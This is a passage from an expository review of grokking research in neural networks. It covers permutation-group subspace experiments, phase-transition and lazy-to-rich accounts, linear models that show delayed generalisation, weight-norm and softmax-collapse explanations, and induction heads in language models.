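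They could calculate the whole course of training for an idealised network that multiplies k weighted sums, each taken over its own block of m digits with one relevant digit per block. If all the weights start at 1, those on irrelevant digits never change, while the weight w on each relevant digit follows

dw/dt = w^(k−1).

For k = 3 the solution is w = 1/(1 − t), with time measured so that w becomes infinite at t = 1. Halfway through, w has only doubled. In a block of 10,000 digits, the irrelevant ones together produce noise of about 100, so the network barely beats chance until w is a sizeable fraction of 100. By a rough calculation, the error is 49 per cent at t = 0.97 and 1 per cent at t = 0.996. Barak and colleagues proved more generally that, for k of at least 3, the share of training time that passes before the error falls to 49 per cent is at least 1 − O(m^(1−k/2)), which approaches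 1 as the blocks get longer.

Their main experiments show hidden progress without grokking, because the network never overfits a fixed training set. When they used small fixed training sets with weight decay, the networks fitted the training data first and generalised later.

### A destination computed before training

Restricted and excluded loss depend on frequencies that researchers read off the finished network. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (December 2026) removed this dependence by calculating, before training, where the network should end up.

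The main task was to combine permutations of five objects. There are 120 permutations, and applying one after another gives another permutation, so the full table has 14,400 entries. The training set held 40 per cent of them, which left 8,640 for testing. Over 20 runs, a network with one hidden layer took a median of 390 steps to fit the training set and a median of 64,050 to reach 95 per cent test accuracy, with a range of 27,600 to 160,500.

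In modular addition, any list of values, one per number, is a mixture of waves. For permutations, the counterparts of waves are called irreducible representations. Each one assigns every permutation a d × d matrix, so that multiplying two permutations' matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. The permutations of five objects have seven of these representations, with d equal to 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. Each of the d² positions in the matrix gives a list of 120 values, one per permutation. There are 1 + 1 + 16 + 16 + 25 + 25 + 36 = 120 such lists, and any list of values over the permutations is a mixture of them.

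Jeong and colleagues argue that a network needs representations that tell all the permutations apart, and that it needs every position of the ones it uses. The smallest that qualify are the two with d = 4. Either would give the network 16 of the 120 dimensions available to its embeddings, and Jeong and colleagues call such a set of dimensions a target subspace. They extract it with the formula

P = (d/120) Σ χ(g) L_g,

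where the sum runs over all permutations g, χ(g) is the sum of the diagonal entries in g's matrix, and L_g is the 120 × 120 matrix that combines every permutation with g. All of this follows from the multiplication table, without any training.

They then confined the network's embeddings and output weights to the target subspace. Ten such networks generalised at a median of 150 steps, before fitting their training sets at 220. Networks confined to a random 16-dimensional subspace couldn't fit the training set at all. Confinement to the target subspace gave the networks much of the solution, but they still had to learn how to combine the quantities they received, and this took very little time. Most of the ordinary delay must therefore come from something other than learning to combine the right quantities.

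Networks that merely started closer to the target also generalised sooner. Jeong and colleagues define alignment, A, as the share of the embeddings' squared size that lies in the target subspace. A random start gives about 16/120, or 0.133. They rotated the starting embeddings to 13 higher levels of alignment and fitted the number of steps before generalisation, τ, with

τ = 447 + 107/A^3.16.

At A = 0.4 the formula gives about 2,400 steps. For ordinary runs, which Jeong and colleagues had left out of the fit, it gives 63,158, against an observed median of 64,050. Rotating the embeddings towards a random subspace made no difference. A formula of this shape can be derived by assuming that alignment grows in proportion to a power of itself, much like the weight in Barak's idealised network. Jeong and colleagues don't claim to have shown that alignment grows this way, and in real runs it doesn't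 always rise steadily.

They also tested what happens without a target subspace, by removing every representation that tells all the permutations apart. This left two of the 120 dimensions. One is constant, and the other records only whether a permutation is even or odd, meaning whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps. From that, a network can work out whether the combined permutation is even or odd, but 60 permutations fit either way, so it can get at most 1/60 of the whole table right. All ten trained networks stopped at 149 of the 8,640 test cells, about one in 58. (The ceiling for those particular cells is 180, because some answers happen to occur more often among them.)

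The ceiling is a striking prediction, but it is little evidence about the delay, because no network can combine permutations it can't distinguish, however long it trains. The experiment also doesn't show that the network needs those particular 16 dimensions, because Jeong and colleagues removed the larger representations too, and those also distinguish all the permutations. They accept that their case for a search depends on the timing experiments.

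The runs without intervention are more informative about when the mechanism forms. Median alignment rose from 0.133 at the start to 0.545 when the networks generalised and 0.905 at the end of training. Eight of the 20 networks generalised fully without ever exceeding 0.57. All 20 settled on the same one of the two candidates, which other researchers had found by analysing trained networks. For much of the delay, though, the networks were using something else. At step 10,000, the even-or-odd representation made up 96 per cent of the part of the scores that followed any general rule. The representation the networks eventually settled on fell to a low point in the middle of the delay, then grew about sixtyfold before the network generalised.

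This supports the fourth premise better than modular addition does. The networks learned a true but nearly useless part of the rule early, and the part that solves the task became strong only late. The old mechanism had weakened greatly before the new one could solve much of the task. At step 45,000, the remainder of the scores, which Jeong and colleagues count as memorising, gave the right answer for only 2 per cent of the table, down from a peak near 40 per cent, while test accuracy was still 2.5 per cent.

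To test whether alignment causes generalisation or merely accompanies it, Jeong and colleagues paused 20 runs at step 5,000 and rotated the embeddings to an alignment of 0.7. These runs generalised 2.4 times sooner than the originals, while an equally large rotation towards a random subspace sped them up by a factor of only 1.1. So alignment is a cause, but it can't be the only one. According to the formula, a network that starts at 0.7 generalises in about 780 steps. A network with the median delay, rotated to 0.7 at step 5,000, would still need about 27,000 steps at 2.4 times the normal speed. Something it acquired in those 5,000 steps must be slowing it down, and the obvious candidate is the memorising mechanism. The claim that the delay is simply the time the search takes is therefore too strong.

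### Compression follows the jump

Another possibility is that the network generalises because it becomes simpler. Mehendale and Chopra tested this with effective rank, roughly the number of independent patterns that a weight matrix makes real use of. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the strengths of these patterns, scaled to add up to 1, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ σ_i ln σ_i).

A matrix with k equally strong patterns has an effective rank of k.

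In the transformer, the effective rank of the weights leading into the neurons began to fall about 1,900 steps before test accuracy reached 95 per cent, when test accuracy was already around 34 per cent. It fell fastest about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95 per cent, whether that happened at step 6,500 or step 21,000. From step 4,000 to the end of training, it fell by 60 per cent in networks that generalised, but by only 15 to 23 per cent in seven that memorised and never generalised. In the two-layer network, the effective rank began to fall on average about 6,400 steps after test accuracy passed 95 per cent.

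The timing suggests that compression doesn't start the process, and their interventions support this. The finished transformer needs about 13 patterns in these weights. A network limited to 32 patterns from the beginning took about as long to generalise as a comparable network without the limit, and tighter limits delayed generalisation. Limiting the embedding prevented 15 of 20 runs from generalising at all. Jeong and colleagues likewise found that networks generalised less often when the number of embedding dimensions was limited without choosing which ones. Having few dimensions helps only if they are the right ones, so the limit doesn't help a network that still has to find them. These results don't refute Varma's efficiency account, which concerns the size of the weights and not their rank.

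### Phase transitions

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) argue in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* that grokking has the same mathematical structure as a first-order phase transition, an abrupt change from one kind of state to another. For example, when water vapour condenses, its density jumps from the vapour's value to the liquid's. Both states are stable at the transition, and droplets of liquid exist inside the vapour.

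In one of their models, a network learns to imitate a cubic function that depends on a single direction in its input. For each neuron, they calculate the overlap Φ between its weights and that direction. The probability of each overlap follows

ln p(Φ) = −d S(Φ) + constant,

where d is the number of inputs and S is a curve whose lowest points mark the likeliest states. At first the only lowest point is at Φ = 0, where the neuron is unrelated to the target. As the amount of data increases, two more form near +1 and −1, and at the transition they become as deep as the one at zero. When d is large, almost no neurons have an overlap in between. Rubin and colleagues compared this with 200 trained networks at each of several sizes, and the transition became sharper as the networks grew. Their second model adds with a modulus, and they derive the same sequence of states for it.

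The mixed state, which corresponds to droplets in vapour, is the most useful part for the fourth premise. In this state, some neurons have switched to the target and others haven't. Each neuron either has the new feature or lacks it, but the proportion that have it changes with the amount of data, so the network as a whole acquires the feature by degrees as the data increases. Rubin and colleagues study networks that have trained until their statistics settle, and ask how the result depends on the amount of data, the noise or the number of neurons. The transition they describe therefore doesn't happen over the course of training. Their main calculation also uses an approximation that removes the gap between training and test performance.

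In a later paper, *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026), Bi, Zhang and colleagues point out that a steep curve from a single network size can't establish a phase transition, because real transitions sharpen in a specific way as a system grows. They varied the modulus and the share of the table used for training, and measured how far the network's internal activity was concentrated in five directions. The change from diffuse to concentrated activity became sharper with larger moduli and stayed near a training share of 0.4. The differences between repeated runs also kept growing with the modulus, which is strong evidence against a smooth change. But the runs didn't form the two separate groups expected in a first-order transition, so Bi and colleagues leave the type of transition open. They too compared the end states of training runs, not moments during training.

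Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, do describe a transition in time. In their account the network sits in a hollow of the loss landscape until random variation between batches of examples pushes it over a barrier into a deeper one. The expected wait τ obeys

ln τ = constant + E/T,

where E is the height of the barrier and T is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. They tested this on linear networks, which only compute weighted sums. A network that they deliberately started in a hollow stayed there for about 5,500 epochs and then escaped abruptly, while one with random starting weights needed about ten. This makes it a possible mechanism, but it doesn't seem to explain the permutation networks. Jeong and colleagues trained on the whole training set at every step, so there was no variation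 between batches, and the networks still grokked. Adding noise and then increasing its power a hundredfold changed the delay by a factor of only 1.1.

There may be no barrier between memorising and generalising. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) summarises work by Zhang and colleagues, who compare grokking to the slow settling of glass. They found that generalising networks occupy a much larger part of the space of possible weights than memorising ones, and that the number of available states doesn't collapse between the two. On this view, the network generalises late because it moves through that space slowly.

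### From fixed to learned features

The other account of a change in kind concerns features, the quantities that a network computes from its input and then combines into an answer. While the weights w stay close to their starting values w₀, the output for an input x is approximately

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀).

In what researchers call lazy training, the slopes ∇f(w₀, x) are fixed by the random starting weights, so training only adjusts how much each slope counts. If the weights move far enough to change the slopes, the network learns new features, which is called rich training. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose that a grokking network first fits its training examples with its starting features and generalises once it has learned better ones.

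Their main example is a function that squares a weighted sum of D inputs. The starting features suit linear functions much better than quadratic ones, so a network that keeps them needs on the order of D² examples, while one that learns its own features needs only on the order of D. With 100 inputs, that means roughly ten thousand examples compared with a few hundred. With a number of examples between these two, the network can fit the training set with features that generalise badly and still find good ones eventually. Kumar and colleagues saw delayed generalisation in this range without weight decay, while the total size of the weights was growing. They tracked loss rather than accuracy because, in a task with continuous answers, one can produce almost any accuracy curve by choosing what counts as correct.

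They could also control the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant. A large constant keeps training lazy for longer, because small changes in the weights are enough to fit the data. As they reduced the constant, the delay shrank smoothly until it disappeared, including in the type of transformer that Nanda studied. *Position* (2025) therefore treats grokking as a consequence of poor starting conditions.

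This account fits the distinction between refinement and a change of algorithm unusually well. Lazy training is refinement, because the network keeps the same intermediate quantities and changes only their coefficients, while in rich training the quantities themselves change. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the second stage as "a significant reorganization of the network's learned features". In any real network, though, the features start to change at once, since they stay exactly fixed only in the limit of an infinitely large output constant. It is therefore more accurate to say that the network learns them slowly than that it starts learning them late.

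The lazy-training explanation also has difficulty with transformers trained under strong weight decay. In Mehendale and Chopra's runs, weight decay multiplied every weight by 0.999 at each step, which shrank the contribution of the starting weights to 2 per cent of its original size by step 4,000. The earliest run to generalise did so at step 6,500, so the networks can't have been relying on the features they started with for the rest of the wait. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) offers a version of the explanation that fits these runs better. In this version, training first moves quickly to the solution that lazy training would give, then drifts slowly through other solutions that also fit the data, towards smaller weights.

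### Gradual change and new algorithms

A network can learn a new algorithm gradually, rather than only improve the one it had. Training always changes weights in small steps, so if gradual change ruled out a new algorithm, no network could ever learn one, even from random starting weights. But networks with random weights don't add by rotation, and some do after training, so they acquired that algorithm through small steps.

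It is easy to construct such a path between memorising and rotation. Take a network that contains both mechanisms in separate neurons, and let a number s between 0 and 1 set how much each contributes:

score = (1 − s) × memorised score + s × rotation score.

On the training sums, both mechanisms favour the right answer, so the network gets them right at every value of s. On an unseen sum, the answer changes once, when rotation begins to outweigh memorising, and nothing else changes abruptly. Overwriting the summed angles with those from another sum would leave the output unchanged at s = 0, but at s = 1 the output would follow the new angles. The network can therefore move gradually from one procedure to a very different one.

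Real training seems to follow paths of this kind. Luo, Gagné and colleagues (2026), in *A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking*, picture the networks that fit the training set as a ball in the space of all possible weights. The networks that generalise form its core, and those that only memorise form a shell around it. Training enters the shell from outside and moves inwards, so a network can go from memorising to generalising while still fitting the training set throughout.

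Even if the rotation mechanism grows continuously from almost nothing, the network was not necessarily using it weakly all along. In the permutation networks, 13 per cent of the embeddings lie in the target subspace at the start, but only because that subspace has 16 of the 120 dimensions, and any other 16 would hold as much. Small amounts of the right quantities don't amount to an algorithm if the answers don't depend on them. Gradual growth does count against the idea that the network learns the rule at the moment its accuracy jumps.

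An abrupt change is no better evidence that an algorithm is new. Barak's idealised network multiplies the same weighted sums throughout training, yet its error falls sharply in the final few per cent of training. Ersoy and Wiesner's linear networks only ever compute a weighted sum, but they still jump from one solution to another.

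## Whether a long delay is a sign of a new algorithm

The fifth premise extends findings about a few well-studied networks into a general rule that a network that generalises long after fitting its training set has probably changed its algorithm. The rule fails because some models that keep one procedure throughout also show long delays, and some networks acquire the same new algorithm without any delay.

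### A delay from arithmetic alone

Suppose a model's training loss and test loss both shrink exponentially at the same rate, and the test loss is always 1,000 times larger:

L_train = A exp(−t/T), L_test = 1,000 A exp(−t/T).

Suppose also that accuracy becomes high once the loss falls below some threshold ε. The training loss reaches ε at t = T ln(A/ε) and the test loss at t = T ln(1,000 A/ε). The difference is T ln 1,000, or about 6.9T, whatever the values of A and ε. If T is 10,000 steps, test accuracy rises about 69,000 steps after training accuracy, although the model has been improving in the same way all along.

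Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) showed in *Grokking in Linear Estimators* that linear regression behaves almost exactly like this, and in their subtitle they call it a model that "groks without understanding". Each input is a list of d random numbers, and the right answer is a fixed weighted sum of them. The model has to learn the weights from N examples, and an answer counts as correct if its squared error is below a threshold.

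The test loss is larger because a limited set of examples varies a lot in some directions and very little in others. If the weights are wrong in a direction where the training examples hardly vary, the mistake barely affects the training answers, so training corrects it slowly. New examples vary equally in every direction on average, so there the mistake counts in full. Writing λ for d/N, the number of inputs per training example, and η for the learning rate, Levi and colleagues found that late in training, for λ below 1,

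L_test ≈ L_train / (1 − √λ)², with T = 1/(4η(1 − √λ)²).

The delay is then T times the logarithm of the ratio between the losses, as in the simple case. With their learning rate of 0.01, the formula gives:

| Inputs per training example | Test loss divided by training loss | T (steps) | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 100 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 291 | 716 |
| 0.75 | 56 | 1,390 | 5,600 |
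| 0.938 | 1,010 | 25,200 | 174,000 |

These figures hold for very small thresholds, and looser ones give shorter delays. But as with networks trained on modular arithmetic, slightly less data makes the delay much longer. With more input dimensions than training examples (λ above 1), the training data doesn't vary at all along some directions, and the test loss never falls below 1 − 1/λ of its starting value. So a linear model also has a critical amount of data below which it never generalises.

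The model computes a weighted sum of its inputs throughout training. Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking here is "an artifact of the definition of accuracy". Their equations also described a network with a layer of 200 non-linear neurons fairly well.

A defender of the premise could reply that the two cases have different loss curves. In Levi's model, without weight decay, the test loss falls at every step. In the famous run by Power and colleagues, it rose for about 100,000 steps before it fell. This difference rules out Levi's explanation for that run and is a good reason to plot test loss as well as accuracy. It doesn't show that the network found a new algorithm, because test loss can also rise for a reason unrelated to algorithms, discussed below with numerical error.

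### Other models that keep their procedure

A delay can also depend on the choice of test examples. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* studies a classifier that divides a plane with a straight line and labels each point by the side it falls on. The true boundary passes through the origin. Late in training, only the points nearest the boundary affect the line, and if one class has more of them, this imbalance shifts the line away from the origin. The line's distance from the origin is |b|/‖w‖, where b is an offset that settles at a fixed value and w is the vector of weights. Since ‖w‖ grows only like the logarithm of the training time, the line takes exponentially long to move back.

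This classifier reached full accuracy within about 100 epochs on ordinary test points, which were spread over a square ten units wide. On test points within 0.01 of the true boundary, accuracy recovered only after about 100,000 epochs. The training was the same, so the long delay came entirely from testing the classifier where small errors matter most. The researchers say that they "do not observe grokking in its usual form", and their result is best taken as a warning about how test sets are chosen.

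*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* comes closer to the usual story of memorising followed by generalising. Each example has one weak but perfectly reliable feature and hundreds of noise features. The model is a weighted sum that first fits the training set mostly with the noise. The coefficient θ on the reliable feature, scaled so that 1 is the ideal value, grows slowly from a small starting value θ₀. Without weight decay, the time needed to reach a target test accuracy is approximately

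t = n/(2s(n − d)) × ln[(1 − θ₀)δ / (θ₀(1 − δ))],

where n is the number of examples, d the number of noise features, s the strength of the reliable feature and δ the value of θ at which the model reaches the target. With 400 examples, 360 noise features and a strength of 0.01, the model reaches 95 per cent accuracy when θ is about 0.83. Starting from θ₀ = 0.01, this takes about 3,100 units of training time. Starting from 0.0001, it takes 5,400. The extra 2,300 units reflect only a smaller starting coefficient.

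Weight decay makes this model slower. At a strength of 0.0001, the same calculation gives about 3,900 units instead of 3,100, and at 0.001 the model never reaches the target. But in modular addition, moderately stronger weight decay shortens the delay. Similar accuracy curves can therefore respond to the same change in opposite ways, which is strong evidence that they have different causes.

This model adds up the same inputs throughout training and changes only how much each one counts. That is refinement, even though one could describe it as a switch from the noise to the reliable feature, much like the way the toy network of Pearce and colleagues came to ignore 27 of its 30 digits. Other work finds delays in closely related models. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that grokking occurs in ridge regression, which is linear regression with a form of weight decay, and *Grokking at the Edge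 of Linear Separability* (2024) describes a solvable model that groks without regularisation or numerical error.

The linear regression that Miller and colleagues made grok in 2023 needed a contrived set-up. They used two training points, gave the model three misleading inputs besides the useful one, and started it with a weight of 0.0005 on the useful input and 0.9 on each of the others. Their Gaussian processes are more convincing, because they grokked from ordinary starting values. A Gaussian process predicts the answer for a new input from the answers for similar training inputs. In its simplest form, similarity is

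k(x, x′) = α exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)),

and training adjusts the height α and the length ℓ over which similarity fades.

Miller and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to a sine wave from three sets of starting values. From one set, the model first fitted the training points with a needlessly complicated curve and generalised only later. It made predictions by comparison with known examples throughout, and only the settings of its similarity formula changed. Miller and colleagues propose that grokking can occur in any model whose training balances error against complexity, if complicated solutions are easier to reach than simple ones. They don't claim that this is the only cause.

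Miller and colleagues also lengthened the delay in neural networks by attaching random binary digits to the inputs. Across six operations modulo 7, the delay grew roughly exponentially as they increased the number of digits from 10 to 40. The digits don't affect the answer, so the rule was the same in every version. A longer delay is therefore not a sign of a more sophisticated algorithm, and may only reflect more irrelevant information in the inputs.

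Linear models can show a long delay even though they always compute a weighted sum, so a delay doesn't require a new algorithm. This doesn't settle what a delay means in neural networks that can learn new intermediate quantities. To find out, researchers have to look at what causes the delay in those networks.

### Weight size

Liu and colleagues trace many delays to networks that start with weights that are too large. If they fix the total size of the weights, w, and train only their direction, a network can fit a small training set at almost any size above some minimum. Test loss, however, is lowest near a particular size w_c and rises on either side. A network that starts well above w_c fits its training examples quickly without getting any smaller. Weight decay then shrinks the weights at some rate γ, so w = w₀ exp(−γt), and the network reaches the right size after

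t = ln(w₀/w_c)/γ.

If a network's weights shrink by 0.1 per cent per step, they take about 690 steps to reach the right size from twice that size, and about 2,080 steps from eight times that size. Halving the weight decay doubles both figures. Liu and colleagues found that the time to generalise was inversely proportional to weight decay, over about two orders of magnitude, in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied.

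This let them produce the delay deliberately. They trained a network to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using 1,000 reviews and starting weights six times their usual size. It fitted the reviews within 100 steps but didn't begin to generalise until about step 1,000. With ordinary starting weights, there was no delay. They also trained Nanda's kind of transformer on modular addition while keeping the overall size of its weights constant and fairly small, and training and test accuracy rose almost together.

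Even so, Liu and colleagues think the most dramatic cases do involve new internal representations. An image classifier with a mediocre representation may still get 95 per cent of test images right, while a network with a bad representation of numbers does no better than guessing. But even a delay followed by a jump from almost nothing to perfect accuracy may not indicate a new algorithm, because the size of the jump depends on how the task scores a partly correct solution. Accuracy in Levi's linear regression also climbs from a few per cent to nearly 100, because the threshold for a correct answer is so strict.

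Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, turned the idea about weight size into a formula for the delay:

delay ∝ (1/γ) ln(‖θ_mem‖² / ‖θ_post‖²),

where ‖θ_mem‖ is the weight norm when the network has fitted its training set, ‖θ_post‖ is the norm after it generalises and γ is again the rate at which training shrinks the weights. They tested it in 293 runs on modular addition, modular multiplication and parity. The predicted inverse relation with weight decay accounted for 97 per cent of the variance in the delay. A version that forecasts the delay from measurements made when the network first fits its training set was off by 35 per cent on average.

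The squared norms in their experiments differed by factors of between 7.5 and 28.5. Because of the logarithm, the largest of these ratios implies a delay only about two thirds longer than the smallest, so the delay depends far more on how fast the weights shrink. The formula has no term for the algorithm, and it would give the same delay if the smaller weights carried out a tidier version of the old computation. In modular addition they carry out a new one, and Varma's efficiency account explains why it needs less weight, but we know it is new from looking inside the network.

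Truong and colleagues also argue that this kind of delay requires the weight norm to fall. In all 15 of their parity runs, the norm rose and the network generalised without delay, which fits the claim. But their theorem assumes training with weight decay, and networks trained without it can grok while their weights grow.

### Numerical error

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, produced such networks while investigating why grokking so often seems to need weight decay. Their explanation starts with softmax, the usual formula for turning a network's scores z into probabilities:

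p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_k).

As in Varma's account, a network that already ranks every right answer first can lower its training loss just by enlarging its scores, and many networks can do this by enlarging all their weights. Prieto and colleagues found that once a network had fitted its training set, its weight updates pointed largely in the direction that enlarges the weights. In the output layer, the similarity between the two directions reached 0.9, where 1 means identical.

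Most of each training step therefore goes into making the scores larger, and very little into changing the answers. This can also raise test loss during the delay, because larger scores make the network more confident in its wrong answers to unseen sums, even if its algorithm hasn't changed. The rising test loss in Power's run is therefore weak evidence about the algorithm.

If the scores keep growing, training can stop. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number below about 0.0000001 to 1 gives exactly 1. Once the right answer's score leads every other by about 16, the other terms in the softmax sum are rounded away. The computer calculates a loss of exactly zero, and the example no longer pushes the right answer's score up or down. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. In their experiments, networks without weight decay sometimes began to generalise and then stopped when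 the collapse set in. With 64-bit arithmetic, the collapse came later and the networks generalised further.

They tested the explanation with two changes to training. The first replaces the exponential in softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 for x ≥ 0, and s(x) = 1/(1 − x) for x < 0.

Without weight decay, a network with two hidden layers, trained on 40 per cent of the table for addition modulo 113, stayed at chance when it used ordinary softmax. When a new function replaced softmax, the network grokked while its weight norm rose substantially, so grokking does not require the norm to fall.

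The second change removes the delay. At each step, the researchers take the gradient ∇L, which gives the direction of the weight update, and subtract the part that lies along the current weights θ:

∇L − (θ·∇L / θ·θ) θ.

The network can then no longer lower its loss just by enlarging all its weights together. A transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100 per cent test accuracy within 400 steps, with no initial period of overfitting. Prieto and colleagues also removed the delay by replacing the arbitrary symbol for each number with a random string of 14 binary digits. Training and test accuracy then rose together, although the arithmetic problems were the same.

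Numerical error can't explain every delay, since the solvable linear models grok without it. It can also occur in training with weight decay, and *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) tests remedies for related precision problems in modular arithmetic networks trained this way. More generally, growing scores can delay a network's progress for thousands of steps, whatever it eventually learns. If it does learn the rotation algorithm, it has learned a new algorithm, but the length of the delay is weak evidence of how hard that algorithm was to find.

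### The same features without the delay

Most experiments on grokking compare a network before the jump with the same network afterwards. Isolating the effect of the delay requires a second network that reaches the same accuracy without one. In *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025), Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues trained such pairs. They kept the data, architecture and weight decay the same and changed only the scale of the starting weights. They counted a run as grokking if the delay was longer than the time the network took to fit its training set. Networks with larger starting weights grokked, while those with smaller ones learned steadily.

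The first task was addition modulo 113, for which a network with a single layer of 512 neurons trained on 70 per cent of the addition table. The second task, taken from physics, was to classify snapshots of a 16 × 16 grid of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down, as ordered or disordered. Neighbouring magnets tend to line up at low temperatures and point in random directions at high temperatures. The training set for this task had 300 snapshots.

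Two quantities could help with the second task. Magnetisation is the number of magnets pointing up minus the number pointing down. Energy depends on how many neighbouring pairs disagree. Either usually works, but the researchers included ordered snapshots that a network using magnetisation would misclassify. For instance, if the left half of the grid points up and the right half points down, the magnetisation is zero, as in a disordered state. But only 32 of the 512 neighbouring pairs disagree (the grid wraps around at its edges), compared with about 256 in a random grid. A network that measures energy would therefore classify the snapshot as ordered.

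In both tasks, the grokked and steadily trained networks learned much the same features. In modular addition, each neuron responded mostly to waves of one frequency. The researchers measured this with the ratio that Doshi and colleagues used, which is one half when a neuron relies equally on the sine and cosine of a single frequency. The ratio averaged 0.43 for grokked networks and 0.53 for steadily trained ones. In the magnet task, nearly all the neurons in the last hidden layer of a typical network tracked the energy almost perfectly, with or without grokking.

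In three of the grokked magnet runs, however, many neurons followed the magnetisation instead. The comparison also shows only which quantities the neurons respond to, so later steps of the computation may differ. But the result agrees with Nanda's finding that transformers trained on at least 60 per cent of the table learned the rotation algorithm without a delay. Jeong's permutation networks also generalised almost at once when the researchers confined them to the right dimensions. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a 2025 finding that small subnetworks taken from grokked models learn with much less delay when retrained from their original starting weights.

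The clearest difference between Manning-Coe's networks was in how many weights they could lose. The researchers deleted a growing share of the smallest weights in each layer and calculated the average test accuracy a over all shares from zero to one. They defined compressibility as

c = 1/(1 − a).

A network that stayed perfectly accurate until it had lost 90 per cent of its weights and then got everything wrong would have a = 0.9 and c = 10. In modular addition, steadily trained networks were more compressible the smaller their starting weights, but starting size made no significant difference among grokked networks. This counts against the idea that a long delay leads to an especially economical solution.

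With stronger weight decay and small starting weights, steadily trained networks could lose 95 per cent of their weights with a 5 per cent drop in accuracy. But in that extreme case the neurons no longer specialised in single frequencies, so these networks may have been doing something different. The advantage disappeared with 200 examples per training step instead of 64, and no similar pattern appeared in the magnet task. Grokking is evidently only one of the details of training that affect how compressible a network is.

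The two tasks also differed during the delay. In modular addition, the neurons became steadily more specialised in single frequencies while test accuracy stayed flat, much as one would expect from Nanda's progress measures. In the magnet task, Manning-Coe and colleagues saw no such hidden progress, and the neurons' correlation with energy stayed roughly constant until the network began to generalise.

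Early in the grokking runs on magnets, training moved the weights almost straight towards zero, shrinking them all by about the same proportion. In many networks, shrinking every weight by the same proportion doesn't change how the network ranks the possible answers. The magnet network may therefore have given nearly the same answers for most of its delay, until its weights were small enough for learning to resume. Other measurements might still reveal progress that these missed. On the available evidence, a new mechanism can grow over thousands of steps during a delay, but it is also possible for hardly anything to happen for that long.

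### When a delay counts as evidence

A delayed curve shows at least that whatever produced the network's answers when it first fitted its training examples didn't work well enough on the test examples, and that more training on the same data corrected this. Anyone who had stopped at perfect training accuracy would have underestimated what the network could learn.

A long delay is evidence of a new algorithm only if delays are more likely when a network learns one than when it doesn't. Setting aside the linear models and considering only networks that can learn new intermediate quantities may not meet this condition. Most of those networks may well learn some during a long delay, as the lazy-to-rich account of Kumar and colleagues suggests, but networks that generalise promptly also start from random weights and learn new quantities. If nearly all of them do so, with or without a delay, then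 a delay is almost no evidence that a particular network has.

Evidence of a new algorithm has to come from comparing what the network relies on before and after the jump in test accuracy. Nanda's excluded loss makes this comparison for the training examples, and swapping internal quantities could also make it. This evidence would be just as good if there had been no delay. A matched network trained without the delay is a useful control because it can show whether a feature found after grokking is related to the delay.

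When researchers can't interpret a network's internal quantities, they can plant wrong answers in the training set, as Doshi and colleagues did. If the network first repeats the planted errors and later corrects them, it has started to rely on a general pattern instead of memorized answers. But this doesn't identify the new mechanism or show that it differs in kind from the old one. A linear model fitted to mostly correct data can also correct a few wrong answers once weight decay has made it fit less of the noise.

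## Late changes of mechanism in language models

Most of the networks described so far learned one small task with an exact rule, but many people who cite grokking are more interested in large language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, suggests that much longer training can bring a shift "from memorization to understanding" without new data, which would be useful now that developers are running out of high-quality text. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text, and no single rule gives the right answer. Researchers have examined the mechanism as well as the score in a few language models and in small networks built to resemble them.

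### Induction heads

The best-known change of mechanism in language models happens early in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic study that followed 34 transformers through training, describes how the models learned to continue repeated sequences. When "Mrs" appears again after "Mrs Dursley", the model raises the probability of "Dursley". Two attention heads, the units that carry information from one position in the text to another, do this together. A head in an earlier layer records at each position which token came just before. A head in a later layer, the induction head, locates a position where the recorded token matches the current one and copies the token there. The procedure works even on random tokens, so it doesn't depend on a stored list of common phrases.

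Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model gained from earlier text by comparing its loss on the 50th token of a passage with its loss on the 500th. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 in models with more than one layer. Because loss is a logarithm, a difference of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same period.

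Single-layer models can't build the two-step mechanism, and they never made this jump. The researchers then altered the attention so that one head could see each token mixed with the one before it, by replacing the key k_j (the vector a head uses to find position j) with

s k_j + (1 − s) k_{j−1},

where training sets s between 0 and 1. With this change single-layer models made the jump too, and deeper ones made it sooner. In small models made only of attention layers, deleting the induction heads removed almost all the benefit of earlier text. Olsson and colleagues did not run deletions on their largest models and had only about 15 snapshots of each, so for those models the evidence is a coincidence in time. Another ability that formed in the same period, such as combining layers in general, could be responsible for part of the gain.

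The models also made new mistakes where copying from earlier text gives the wrong word. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, they became better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Getting worse in such cases would be odd if training had only made the models' earlier predictions more accurate.

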